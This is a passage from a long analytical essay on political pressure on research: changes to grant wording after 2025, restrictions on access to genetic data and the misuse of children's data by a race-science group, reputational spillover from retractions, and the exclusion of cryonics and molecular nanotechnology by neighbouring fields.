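This time researchers did lose grants. NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled or suspended 7,840 of them in 2025, according to *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, a 2026 report by the higher education research organisation Ithaka S+R. The two agencies also awarded about a quarter fewer new grants than usual. Judges ordered them to restore hundreds of grants, but the earth science magazine Eos (2026) reports that the interruptions still slowed or stalled research.

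In March 2025, NIH told its staff to look for projects that did not support DEI but contained "language related to DEI", and to request a new version without that language. The resulting changes were not self-censorship, because the funder had asked for them. A court struck down the instruction in June, but many grant-holders had already changed their summaries, and others did so later.

In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the public summaries of the same NIH projects in successive years. Of the 5,461 continuing projects whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of the terms that NIH's tool would later search for, 39.7 per cent had summaries with none of those terms a year later. In the previous year, only 0.08 per cent of such summaries had lost all their terms. The reviews are the only obvious explanation for such a large and sudden change.

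New grants also changed, though less sharply. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study of NIH abstracts that found a 25 per cent fall in diversity language between January 2024 and June 2025. The study also compared 1,967 pairs of abstracts from the same grants and found that diversity words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words.

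Rewording did not protect everyone. Xie and colleagues found that the government had at some point terminated 46.7 per cent of NIH awards that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8 per cent of all awards, although it may since have reinstated most of those it terminated. The difference remained large when they compared awards from the same NIH institute with similar numbers of listed terms. The government probably terminated these awards because of the people being studied, which different wording could not change.

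### What happened to the research behind the summaries

Xie and colleagues examined 70 projects whose summaries had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group, to see whether the edits had changed only the wording or also the research described. In 20 of them, only the wording had changed. In 49, the edit had altered a stated aim, outcome or other part of the research that concerned the group.

It is much less certain whether the researchers then carried out a different study. Xie and colleagues checked the public register of clinical trials, which the NIH reviews did not cover, for trials whose eligibility rules named a particular group in January 2025. By September 2026, 7 of the 45 trials whose grant summaries had dropped the group's name had also dropped it from their rules, compared with 5 of the 105 whose summaries had not changed. This suggests some real change, but the numbers are small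 enough that chance could explain the difference. Changes in whom researchers recruit also take years to show up.

The edits did clearly affect the government's own statistics. NIH calculates how much it spends on subjects such as minority health using software that classifies grants by their text. Among continuing projects, 99.4 per cent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the minority health category, compared with only 15.7 per cent of those that no longer named a racial or ethnic group. These latter projects, which NIH was still funding, made up about a fifth of the fall in minority health spending that Xie and colleagues traced. The published totals therefore make NIH's cuts to this research look larger than they were.

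Keyword counts published in newspapers have the same weakness. In July 2026 the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* presented such a count as a sign of DEI's decline. The word "women", for example, appeared in over 2 per cent of NSF abstracts in 1990 and in less than 1 per cent in 2025. The analysts said they still had to find out whether the scientists had lost their funding or just changed their language.

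In climate research, changes of topic and changes of wording can occur together. Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026), an article from the news site Grist, reports that 889 NSF grants mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and only 148 did in 2025, a fall of 83 per cent. NSF approved fewer climate projects, but the phrase "extreme weather" also became more common, which suggests that some applicants swapped one phrase for the other. Ethan Roberts, a technician and union president at a Department of Agriculture laboratory, described a subtler change, in which a study of how the climate causes a soybean disease could become a study of the disease, with the weather as background. The researchers might collect the same data but would be answering a slightly different question.

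### What economists wrote

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) looks for changes in economists' interests in their working papers, which the government does not control. Economists usually post these before journal review, so a paper's date is close to when it was written. Grant proposals are a poor source for this because scientists write them to please funders.

Like Furman and colleagues in their study of stem cells, Rohner and colleagues compared American universities that depend heavily on federal research money, and so had more to fear in 2025, with those that depend on it less. They collected 28,081 papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and used a language model to work out what each flagged word meant in its abstract, because "equity" in economics often means shares in a company, and a "race" may be a contest between firms.

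After the list appeared, papers from the more dependent universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use a flagged word about gender, race or the environment, relative to papers from the less dependent ones. That gap is large compared with the roughly 11 per cent of all the papers that used a flagged word in this way. It is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about one time in twenty if the list had made no difference. Part of the gap may also have come from the less dependent universities, where the use of these words rose slightly, if at all.

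The first version of the study, in February 2026, reported a much larger drop of 7.5 points. In that version, Rohner and colleagues measured dependence on NSF alone and used about half as many papers, only 1,623 of them from the most dependent group. After they changed the method, the effect had the same direction but was about a third as large. When they followed individual economists and classified them by their own universities, the drop was only 1.2 points and they could not distinguish it from zero.

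Fear of losing a particular grant does not seem to be the main explanation. Only 17.7 per cent of the American papers acknowledged federal money, and the drop remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded those papers. They think self-censorship is the most likely cause, though they allow that economists may have been responding to what university administrators expected of them.

It is harder to say whether economists changed their topics. In mid-2026 the study's abstract still included the claim that the changes were "not simply semantic but reflect actual paper content". The November version is rightly more cautious. About half the drop came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, but the method could find such papers only if they used a flagged word. An economist who kept studying air pollution but avoided the word "pollution" would appear to have left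 the topic.

To get round this, Rohner and colleagues had the language model classify the subject of each abstract without using the list. Flagged words about the environment became rarer at the more dependent universities, but papers on the topic did not, which suggests that economists kept the subject and changed the vocabulary. The test is less useful for gender and race, because it is difficult to write about women's pay without the word "women", and 85 per cent of papers on these subjects used a flagged word before 2025. Papers on gender or race seemed to become rarer at the more dependent universities, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

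Economists as a whole kept studying these subjects. The number of papers using flagged words in this way rose to more than 500 in 2024 and stayed above 500 in 2025.

### What researchers say they avoid

The evidence that researchers have abandoned research questions comes almost entirely from their own reports. Ithaka S+R surveyed American academics between September and November 2025 and received 4,003 usable responses. Eight per cent said they had lost a federal grant that year, and 40 per cent said federal policy had reduced the research money available to them.

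Twenty per cent said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years. The question was about state laws, not the federal government. By late 2025, 21 states had passed laws restricting how universities deal with subjects such as race and gender, and 29 per cent of respondents in those states said they had avoided a topic. The laws are mainly about teaching, so if the answers are accurate, researchers became cautious well beyond what the laws covered.

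Fewer than 3 per cent of the people who received the survey responded, and those who were angry or frightened probably had more reason to respond, so the percentages may be much too high for academics in general. The differences between disciplines are more persuasive. Compared with social scientists, researchers in education and nursing had about twice the odds of avoiding a topic, and mathematicians had little more than a third of the odds. A mathematician can be just as angry about a state law as a professor of nursing but has far fewer topics to avoid. If respondents had only been expressing their politics, the gap would probably have been smaller.

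Eleven per cent of respondents said that restrictions on research had led them to look for work in another state, abroad or outside universities. In Kempner's smaller group, about 5 per cent had changed careers.

Pressure comes from within academia as well as from politicians. Rohner and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 4 per cent of American faculty said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their research, talks or other publications. They also cite a 2023 paper in which the psychologist Cory Clark and many co-authors, including Geoffrey Miller, argue that scientists often drive the censorship of science. Clark and her co-authors say scientists suppress work to protect themselves, to spare their colleagues trouble, or because they worry that a finding will harm a social group.

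That description is a closer match for behavioural genetics and sociobiology than the events of 2025 are, since no government list kept Wilson away from the subject of race. Such pressure, like the stigma of eugenics, leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The studies of 2003 and 2025 make it more plausible that geneticists changed their plans after 1969, but they don't show how many did.

### Don't all applicants adapt to their funders?

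Applicants have always written what funders want to read, and it may seem unfair to call this self-censorship only when the funder is a conservative government. *A natural experiment in economics* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes a version of this objection. It accepts that the study by Rohner and colleagues shows some threat to science, but also sees "removing incentives for pandering". If economists had been adding gender and race to their papers because it was rewarded, a drop in these topics in 2025 might bring the papers closer to what they wanted to study.

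There is decent evidence that researchers used some of the vocabulary because it was fashionable. Xie and colleagues found that the share of new NIH awards with at least one of the screened terms rose from 6.4 per cent in 2015 to 15.8 per cent in 2024, and that the same investigators were using the terms more often. Rohner and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether economists were already censoring themselves before 2025, or in which direction, because their method measures change rather than distance from a neutral point.

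But deleting some of these words removed information about who was in the studies. When the title of an NIH grant named black populations, the share of black participants in its trials was 60 percentage points higher than in trials from grants whose titles did not. Prairie View A&M University in Texas gives its researchers a list of flagged terms and possible replacements, and warns them that a replacement can obscure "the actual science".

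Kempner also accepts that all researchers shape their proposals to suit funders. She uses "self-censorship" only for changes made because of a political controversy. The distinction is sensible, though it depends on people knowing their own motives. A funder that wants more research on diabetes can announce the priority, and other scientists can argue about whether it is a good one. When investigators drop a study because a congressman might mock it, nobody has decided that the question is unimportant, and people outside the laboratory don't know that they dropped it.

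Adapting a project to one administration's priorities can also put it at risk under the next. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, told Grist that in late 2024 it made sense for his team to promise NSF that they would consult a diverse group of farmers. A few months later, NSF asked them to remove the line and confirm that they would talk to "all American farmers". They did so and got the grant. According to a scientist at the Department of Agriculture, staff on a project about growing plants without soil had labelled it climate research to satisfy the Biden administration, though it had little to do with the climate. The Trump administration eliminated the project because of the label.

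## Restrictions on genetic data and on publication

Geneticists who study behaviour depend on DNA that other people collected and still control, so the data holders can block a study before it begins. An economist, by contrast, can usually remove a risky word from an abstract and keep using the same data.

### Why the samples matter

In the 1970s, a psychologist could start a twin study with a few hundred pairs. A genome-wide association study, in which researchers look for DNA differences associated with a trait, needs far more people. Researchers measure hundreds of thousands of variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs, and test whether people with one version have more of the trait than people with another. Nearly every variant has only a tiny effect on behaviour. One of the first linked to years of schooling accounted for about 0.02 per cent of the variation between people.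 With so many tests, some variants will seem linked to the trait by chance, so geneticists accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. At that threshold, a study needs about 150,000 people to have even a 50 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 per cent.

In 2018 James Lee, a behavioural geneticist at the University of Minnesota, and many colleagues published a study of schooling in 1.1 million people. Most of the data came from the testing company 23andMe and from UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, and losing either source would have made the study far smaller.

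Researchers can combine such results into a polygenic score by adding up the copies of each variant a person carries, weighted by the variant's estimated effect. The 2018 score accounted for 11 to 13 per cent of the variation in schooling among people of European descent, which makes it useful for comparing thousands of people but not for predicting one child's future. Among African Americans it accounted for less than 2 per cent. The score is therefore a poor tool for comparing groups, and it can also reflect environmental differences that correlate with ancestry.

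### From consent form to suspension

NIH controls 28 repositories of human genomic data, the best known of which is the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. Judge White describes how researchers get its data in *Pesta v. Cleveland State University* (2025). They send NIH a description of their project, and a committee checks that it fits what the participants consented to. The researcher and the university then promise to use the data only for that project, not to share it with anyone outside the request, and to report every year on their work and publications. NIH can suspend people who break these promises. According to White, NIH restricts access partly because misleading or degrading uses would make people less willing to take part in studies, leaving researchers with poorer databases.

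Some repositories also have rules about subject matter. NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health data from a diverse sample of Americans, discourages "stigmatizing research". Its *Policy on Stigmatizing Research* (2020) defines this as any project with the potential to promote "marginalization, discrimination, or loss of status", whether or not the researcher intends it. Read literally, this definition could cover a study linking obesity to low income. UK Biobank instead asks whether research is related to health and in the public interest. It also compares finished papers with the approved project and checks that their authors are registered.

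In October 2022 Lee complained in *Don't Even Go There*, an article in City Journal, that NIH was using such rules to put intelligence off limits. He and colleagues at other institutions had applied to study how intelligence, education and health are related. None of the projects concerned race or sex differences. He wrote that NIH sometimes withheld data on these traits because studying their genetics was "stigmatizing", and sometimes withdrew access it had already granted.

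Lee named no refused project and gave no figures, so his account is hard to check. The blogger wyclif mentions in *How (not) to approach controversial genetics research* that the British researcher Stuart Ritchie had also had work vetoed. The terms for one collection of Alzheimer's data prohibited users from studying intelligence, education, income or addiction with it, which is strange because education is related to the risk of Alzheimer's.

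### The children's brain studies

Another group got NIH data by hiding what they wanted it for, as McIntire (2026) reported in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*. In March 2018 John Fuerst, a graduate student, was helping Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, apply for data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. Fuerst wrote that a proposal about sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence. Their collaborator Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger, suggested masking other proposals with "usual medical terms".

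HIV researchers had also reworded their proposals after 2003, but mostly to make their studies sound less provocative to politicians, whereas Fuerst and Kirkegaard wanted to conceal the research question from the committee judging it. Pesta denies misleading NIH, and his third request did mention intelligence and separate analyses of white and African American samples. It presented these as part of a study of how well polygenic scores work across populations.

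In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker published a paper arguing that people of mixed race with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably for genetic reasons. They measured the children's social circumstances only by their parents' education. If children with more African ancestry also had poorer families or worse schools, the analysis could wrongly attribute the effects of those disadvantages to genes. The Harvard geneticist Alexander Gusev called this approach "playacting at doing science".

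Outside scientists complained, and in September NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the data. About a year later, while still investigating him, NIH approved his request for data from a second project, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which was following more than 11,000 children. In 2021 NIH suspended him for three years, its most severe penalty ever. According to White, the violations included studying intelligence under a proposal about mental health, failing to report the 2019 paper, and uploading the children's data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands to predict their skin colour.

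Cleveland State fired Pesta in 2022, and he sued, claiming that it had punished him for his conclusions. A federal appeals court ruled against him in November 2025. His best evidence was that a member of the university's investigating committee had wanted its report to condemn his subject as unethical, but the committee left out most of that language. The university had also approved a sabbatical for Pesta after he said plainly that he would study ancestry and intelligence. This is good evidence that the university fired him for his conduct rather than his topic.

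The penalties did not get the data back, and Fuerst refused to destroy his copy of the Philadelphia data. McIntire counted at least 16 papers that the group had produced from the two studies. One ranked ethnic groups by IQ, with as few as 17 children representing an ethnicity. Lasker used ABCD data to support a post on X claiming that white people had bigger brains than black people. The post received 670,000 views. Some of the funding came from the Pioneer Fund, which gave tens of thousands of dollars to a foundation that Pesta and Fuerst had set up.

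The leaders of both studies decided not to tell the families about the misuse. Angela Laird, who helps run the ABCD Study in Florida, said that many of her participants were black or Hispanic and that reading the papers would upset them. After the families learned of the misuse from the New York Times, the ABCD Study assured them in a question-and-answer page, *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, that nobody had released their names. But several families told the Times that they would never have joined if they had known how people could use their data.

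### Security and subject matter since 2025

After President Trump took office in January 2025, NIH loosened its rules about subject matter and tightened those about security. The All of Us programme revised its policy on 31 January, and McIntire found that the new description of stigmatising research no longer mentioned skin colour, ancestry or ethnicity. But the definition in the programme's *Policy on Stigmatizing Research* (2025) still covers anything that might cause a group to lose status, so officials can still apply it to race.

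Most of the security rules target foreign governments and leaks. NIH barred access from "countries of concern", and in May 2025 it prohibited researchers from sharing generative AI models trained on its restricted human genomic data. In December, NIH (2025) proposed a common policy on which human data need controlled access. None of these measures would have stopped Pesta, an American professor with an approved application. NIH has also introduced training and a knowledge test, but Pesta's collaborators already knew the rules well enough to plan ways to get around them.

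NIH knows of 63 incidents since 2007 in which people improperly released or used its genomic data or left it open to theft, compared with more than 92,000 approved requests. The Government Accountability Office warned in April 2025 that NIH lacked the resources to monitor downloads properly, so the true number may be higher. Checking publications would not reveal every misuse. Kirkegaard wrote in an email that data was useful even for analyses "that one doesn't publish", because it let the group test its beliefs in private.

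### Half a million volunteers in Britain

In October 2024 the Guardian reported on undercover footage from the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, in which members of a race-science network said they had obtained UK Biobank data. Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024) reports that an internal investigation found no evidence that unapproved researchers could access it. UK Biobank said it had blocked Kirkegaard's team because they were not genuine researchers, and that Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have access while still trying to get it. That earlier claim is a good reason to doubt what the network said on film.

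But UK Biobank could not know where every copy of its data was. From 2012 to 2024 it let approved researchers download data and relied on them to delete it when their projects ended. According to an oversight report published by UK Biobank (2026), about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted it. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an article from BMJ Group, reports that researchers had accidentally posted data online so often that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices.

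The oversight report followed a data breach unrelated to race science. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone in China was offering its data for sale on a shopping site. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings. UK Biobank closed its online research platform to everyone, which cut off thesis students and other researchers in the middle of their analyses. By December it was reopening the data in stages, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

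### Explanations, justifications and a journal's guidance

Geneticists also tried to prevent misuse. Since 2013, the consortium behind the big studies of schooling has published long question-and-answer documents with its main papers. In them it explains that there is no "gene for education", that a genetic score cannot predict how far a particular child will go at school, and that the findings do not explain differences between racial groups. These documents can help hurried journalists, but they do little to stop readers who want to misuse the work. The man who murdered ten black people in Buffalo in 2022 cited a paper on the genetics of educational attainment in his manifesto.

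In 2023 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics*, a report by geneticists, social scientists and ethicists who disagreed about this research. It recommends extra care in studying sensitive traits within one group, and it recommends that nobody conduct, fund or publish comparisons between racial or ethnic groups without a compelling justification. All the contributors agreed that researchers must at least show that their design could give valid results. Some also wanted the likely benefits to society to outweigh the risks.

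The first requirement alone would have ruled out the Philadelphia paper, whose design could not separate ancestry from environment. The contributors therefore disagreed only about whether it could be wrong to carry out a study that might work. The report also recommends practices such as stating the size of an effect in the abstract and avoiding population names that readers could easily mistake for names of races.

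The group also sought advice from people outside academia, but this proved difficult. Martschenko, Callier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wrestling with Public Input on an Ethical Analysis of Scientific Research* that these advisers had no obvious role, since the group was writing recommendations and had no study for them to join or oversee.

The journal Nature Human Behaviour went further in August 2022. Under its new guidance, editors could ask for changes to a paper or, in serious cases, refuse or retract it, on the grounds that harm to the people studied might sometimes outweigh the value of publishing. The guidance did not ban findings of difference, so Lee overstated it in writing that the journal had effectively announced it would not publish "the wrong kind of differences between human groups". But authors could not easily predict what editors would consider harmful, and Wyclif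 reports that critics found the guidance vague and open to political abuse. They had a point, because in 2025 officials with the opposite politics applied vague rules to the grants of researchers on gender and race.

A journal has less power than a data committee, because a rejected author can publish elsewhere. Pesta and his colleagues published their 2019 paper in Psych, a journal that Pesta edited.

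### Who should decide?

Supporters of restrictions start with consent. People who join UK Biobank agree to research meant to improve "the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness", and few would expect their DNA to support a ranking of races. The Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026) argues that the misuse of the children's data violated a basic expectation families have when they take part in research. This argument is strong against what Pesta did but much weaker against Lee, who can reply that education and intelligence affect the risk of many diseases, so studying them serves the purpose that participants agreed to.

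The danger of misuse is also real, as the Buffalo murders showed. But if the paper the gunman cited looked for genetic differences within one population, as most genetic studies of schooling do, a rule against racial comparisons would not have covered it. A rule broad enough to cover such papers would end much of behavioural genetics. Erik Parens, an editor of the Hastings Center's special report, said he sympathised with the impulse to ban such research but argued against doing so.

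UK Biobank's withdrawals give some evidence on whether misuse destroys trust. After the Chinese listings, UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants. By 22 May, 158 of them, or about one in 2,700, had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier press reports about insurance companies using the data had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China had led to 166. These numbers are tiny, but they don't show how many people will refuse to join the next study. Black families whose children's data was used to support claims about racial inferiority may react more strongly than British volunteers whose anonymous records briefly appeared for sale. UK Biobank's participants were angriest about hearing of the breach from the news first, which makes the ABCD leaders' decision to say nothing look unwise.

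Opponents argue that officials enforce the rules selectively. In *National Institutes of Health violates academic freedom* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022), the biologist Jerry Coyne objected that NIH restricts taxpayer-funded data to projects it finds ideologically acceptable. Adam Candeub, now the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, compared the discouragement of stigmatising research to the persecution of Galileo. The comparison is overblown, but the two NIH disputes do show a serious flaw in judging applications by their topic. It gives applicants a reason to be vague, which favours the least scrupulous. If Lee's account is right, NIH refused researchers who openly said they wanted to study intelligence, while Pesta obtained data with proposals that obscured his group's real aim.

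Another objection is that restrictions leave sensitive questions to careless people. This is less convincing for racial gaps in IQ, a question many careful geneticists avoid simply because their methods cannot answer it. It is more convincing for Lee's research on intelligence and health, which careful people want to pursue. Critics also need data, since a geneticist who wants to show that the Philadelphia analysis is wrong must be able to rerun it.

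Restrictions on conduct avoid some of these problems. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue (2026) argues that oversight should continue after a committee grants access, and that institutions should be responsible for what happens to the data. If researchers can analyse data only on the holder's computers, and someone checks what they take away, a collaborator cannot keep a private copy and no official has to decide which true findings are stigmatising. The holder can also see analyses that researchers never publish. The main drawback is cost. UK Biobank estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system that should be complete in 2027.

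Nobody appears to have measured how any of these restrictions affect what geneticists study. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* describes delays and workarounds, but delays do not show that anyone has abandoned a topic. NIH could provide a first estimate by publishing how many requests it receives and refuses on each topic, before and after each rule change.

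## How damage spreads to colleagues and neighbouring sciences

NIH penalised Pesta by name, but a scandal can also hurt scientists who had no part in it, even if officials do nothing. Other researchers may stop citing them, or leave their research area for one with a better reputation. The best measurements of this harm come from retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper it has published. Journals retract only about one paper in ten thousand, but each retraction has a date, so economists can compare related research before and after it.

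### Research close to a retracted paper

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, examined 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by 2009. They found other papers on the same narrow subjects using the keywords that professional indexers assign to papers in PubMed, a large database of medical research. After excluding papers that shared an author with the retracted one, they had about 60,000 related papers, all published before the retraction. They compared these with about 110,000 papers printed just before and after each related paper in the same journal issue.

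After a retraction, citations to related papers fell by about 6 per cent relative to the comparison papers, while citations to the retracted papers themselves fell by 69 per cent. Citations to the related and comparison papers had followed the same course before the retraction, and the gap between them was still widening ten years later. Related papers lost about 14 per cent of their citations in the fastest-growing fields, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere. Papers that had cited the retracted paper lost about 15 per cent. Older papers that it had cited gained 6 per cent, presumably because the researchers who stayed in the field went back to work they still trusted.

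Many scientists left subjects affected by retractions. Where the retracted results were clearly unusable, the number of new papers on the subject fell by about 27 per cent relative to control subjects, and NIH funding fell by about 74 per cent. The fall in funding does not necessarily mean that NIH cut grants, because Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant towards a subject only if it led to a paper on that subject within three years. If a scientist kept her grant but used it to study something else, the subject's measured funding still fell.

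Researchers may leave a subject after a retraction because they learn that it has less to offer than they thought. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported spectacular but fraudulent results with transistors made from organic materials. Later research suggested that those materials could not do what he had claimed, so it made sense to drop the subject. Researchers may also leave because they fear for their own reputations. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the fraud came out, researchers avoided everything connected with the paper, and it took until late 2007 for a Harvard team to show that some of its lesser claims were useful.

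To tell these motives apart, Azoulay and colleagues looked only at retracted papers whose results nobody could rely on. Related papers lost almost 8 per cent of their citations when the cause was deliberate deception, but none on average when it was an honest mistake, although the science was equally wrong. Academics also cut their citations to related papers by about 5 per cent, while scientists at companies hardly changed theirs. Scientists at a drug company need a product that works, and they have less to lose if professors disapprove of their topic.

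This is decent but not conclusive evidence that fear for reputation matters. Fraud, unlike a laboratory error, may be a sign of more undiscovered fraud in related work, so a careful reader with no thought of reputation might also cite that work less. And when journals retracted papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, related papers lost no citations. Plagiarism is disgraceful too, but it doesn't cast doubt on the findings. The damage seems to spread to neighbouring research mainly when there is both dishonesty and doubt about the results.

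### People who had worked with a fraudster

Damage can also spread through personal ties. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens examined 36 cases between 1993 and 2008 in which the US Office of Research Integrity had found a scientist guilty of misconduct. They compared 856 people who had published with the guilty scientists in the preceding five years, but had no part in the affected papers, with 1,149 co-authors of scientists who had held similar NIH grants and had not cheated.

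Hussinger and Pellens excluded every paper that the collaborators had written with the guilty scientist. The collaborators' other papers still received 8 to 9 per cent fewer citations than those of the comparison group. The collaborators published as much as before, so they had not given up. The loss fell mostly on those with little reputation to protect them. The least-cited quarter received 34 per cent fewer citations and the next quarter 20 per cent fewer, while the most-cited quarter had no clear loss. The limits on stem-cell funding also did the least harm to scientists at elite universities.

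The gap in citations opened a year before the official finding. Hussinger and Pellens suggest that rumours spread during the investigation, which is plausible, but it makes the start of the damage harder to date than after a retraction. Some citations may also have disappeared because the guilty scientists stopped publishing and therefore stopped citing their colleagues. Hussinger and Pellens still found a loss after subtracting the most citations that could have come from those scientists. They told Retraction Watch (*Work with someone who later commits misconduct?*, 2017) that the result is causal "as long as we believe in the assumptions of our statistical models".

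They also point out that such losses discourage whistleblowers. A junior researcher who reports a colleague's cheating may suffer for having worked with that colleague, and would be safer if nobody found out.

### When nobody doubts the findings

Evidence from fraud cases applies only partly to the controversies around Jensen and Wilson. Someone who learns that a biologist invented data has a reason to distrust similar results, but Jensen's views on race gave nobody a reason to distrust a study of mating in flies. Almost nobody defends invented data, whereas Jensen and Wilson had allies, and their critics had to cite them to attack them. A retracted paper had about 60 related papers on average, and a researcher could leave a subject that small without changing jobs, but leaving behavioural genetics was a much bigger step.

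Sexual misconduct is closer to a political controversy in that the offence has no bearing on whether the research is right. *Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (Widmann, Rose and Chugunova, 2025) found that other researchers cited accused scientists' earlier work less once the allegations were public. The study covered 210 scientists at American universities, according to *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct* (Rion, 2025). Close colleagues in the co-author network reacted more than distant ones, which suggests that most people heard the news from their peers.

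*Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations*, by Maimone, Appel and colleagues, found that citations fell after allegations of sexual misconduct but not after allegations of scientific misconduct. The study included only 15 scholars accused of each kind of misconduct, according to Times Higher Education's *Fewer citations after sex misconduct claims, not research fraud* (2025). Taken at face value, the result would mean that scientists punish bad behaviour more than bad science, but the sample is too small to outweigh the much larger studies of retractions.

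These studies measure what happens to the accused. For innocent associates of people in political disgrace, the best figures come from Hollywood during the Red Scare, when studios refused to hire people blacklisted as suspected communists. Elizabeth Pontikes and two colleagues found that artists' chances of getting work fell by 13 per cent if they had worked with someone on the blacklist, even before the list existed (reported in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2010). For actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer, the fall was 20 per cent. Political stigma can therefore spread to people who could not have known they were taking a risk. The effect may well be smaller in science, because a studio can easily find another actor, while a researcher who needs a particular result often has no substitute for it.

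### Cryobiologists against cryonics

In all these cases, the damage came from many people deciding separately whom to cite or hire. Scientists in an established field can also act together to keep out a neighbouring field that might embarrass them. Luke Muehlhauser examined two examples in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a report for Open Philanthropy. The foundation, which had close ties to effective altruism, was then funding research on risks from advanced AI, a young field with few links to university departments. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled that field as his colleagues saw it in mid-2016.

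Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had both grown very slowly, and Muehlhauser noticed a similar sequence in each. Advocates courted the public and the press before doing much technical work. They also dismissed the scientists in the nearest established field, who might otherwise have supplied recruits and money. Those scientists then used boundary work to keep the newcomers out.

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death and storing them in liquid nitrogen, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The established science closest to it is cryobiology, the study of how cold affects living things. Scientists could discuss the idea of cryonics openly at first. The historian McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, mentions that Gerald Feinberg, a respected physicist at Columbia, discussed it in Physics Today in the 1960s, although most scientists were unimpressed. In January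 1967 the freezing of James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, was front-page news. Muehlhauser says cryobiologists resented seeing an unproven idea get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money.

Cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists from joining. Cryobiologists who were associated with cryonics were passed over for promotion within the societies or asked to resign. Cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They also wrote to the California board that regulated funeral directors, urging it to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

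Muehlhauser took these details from a cryonicist's history, which he warns may be biased. Shoffstall relied heavily on cryonicists' own archives for *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (2016), so his account is not a fully independent check on the movement's version of events. Other historians can check new bylaws and letters to a state board, but it is much harder to establish why a society passed over a particular member.

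Cryobiologists also had better reasons than wounded pride to be hostile to cryonics. Shoffstall describes how the Cryonics Society of New York collapsed in 1974. Five years later, nine abandoned bodies were found, thawed and decomposed, in the California society's crypt at a cemetery in Chatsworth. Scientists who froze cells or tissue for a living understandably did not want the public to confuse their work with cryonics.

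When critics condemned the whole field of behavioural genetics, its researchers defended colleagues whose work they disliked instead of expelling them. Cryobiologists could more easily hope that expelling cryonicists would work, because cryonics had developed mostly outside their science.

### Drexler and the national programme

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. Its originator, the engineer Eric Drexler, does not quite fit Muehlhauser's sequence. McCray records that Drexler published the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book *Engines of Creation*. But the article discussed what might one day be possible, and his technical book *Nanosystems* came out only in 1992. By the early 1990s he had appeared in many newspapers and magazines and, in McCray's words,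 was "a lightning rod for praise and scorn" from other scientists.

In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal programme of research at the scale of atoms and molecules. The scientists and officials who planned it in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler, and they did not need to change a bylaw to exclude him. Muehlhauser instead dates the programme to President George W. Bush in 2003, but agrees that it sidelined Drexler's ideas in favour of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Governments and companies around the world then put billions into nanotechnology, a word Drexler had helped to make famous, but most of what is now called nanotechnology has little to do with assemblers.

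Drexler still had supporters in Silicon Valley. He and his wife, Christine Peterson, had set up the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote his ideas. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the software company Lotus, was an early donor, and programmers who had made money when their companies went public often gave a few thousand dollars each. The institute ran conferences and awarded prizes, some of them to university researchers, so his exclusion was never complete.

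### Exclusion or implausibility?

Both fields may have stayed small only because their central claims were implausible. Nobody has revived a frozen person, and scientists have reason to avoid a project they expect to fail, even if they don't feel insulted. Muehlhauser accepts that this might fully explain the slow growth. He calls his account a set of rough impressions and says he is "very uncertain" whether the publicity, the disparagement or the exclusion made much difference.

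Software millionaires supported Drexler for years, and chemists had no power over them, yet molecular nanotechnology did not become a large field. This is modest evidence that the idea was implausible. But their donations were tiny compared with the money in the federal programme, so we cannot tell what Drexler's supporters would have achieved with a share of it.

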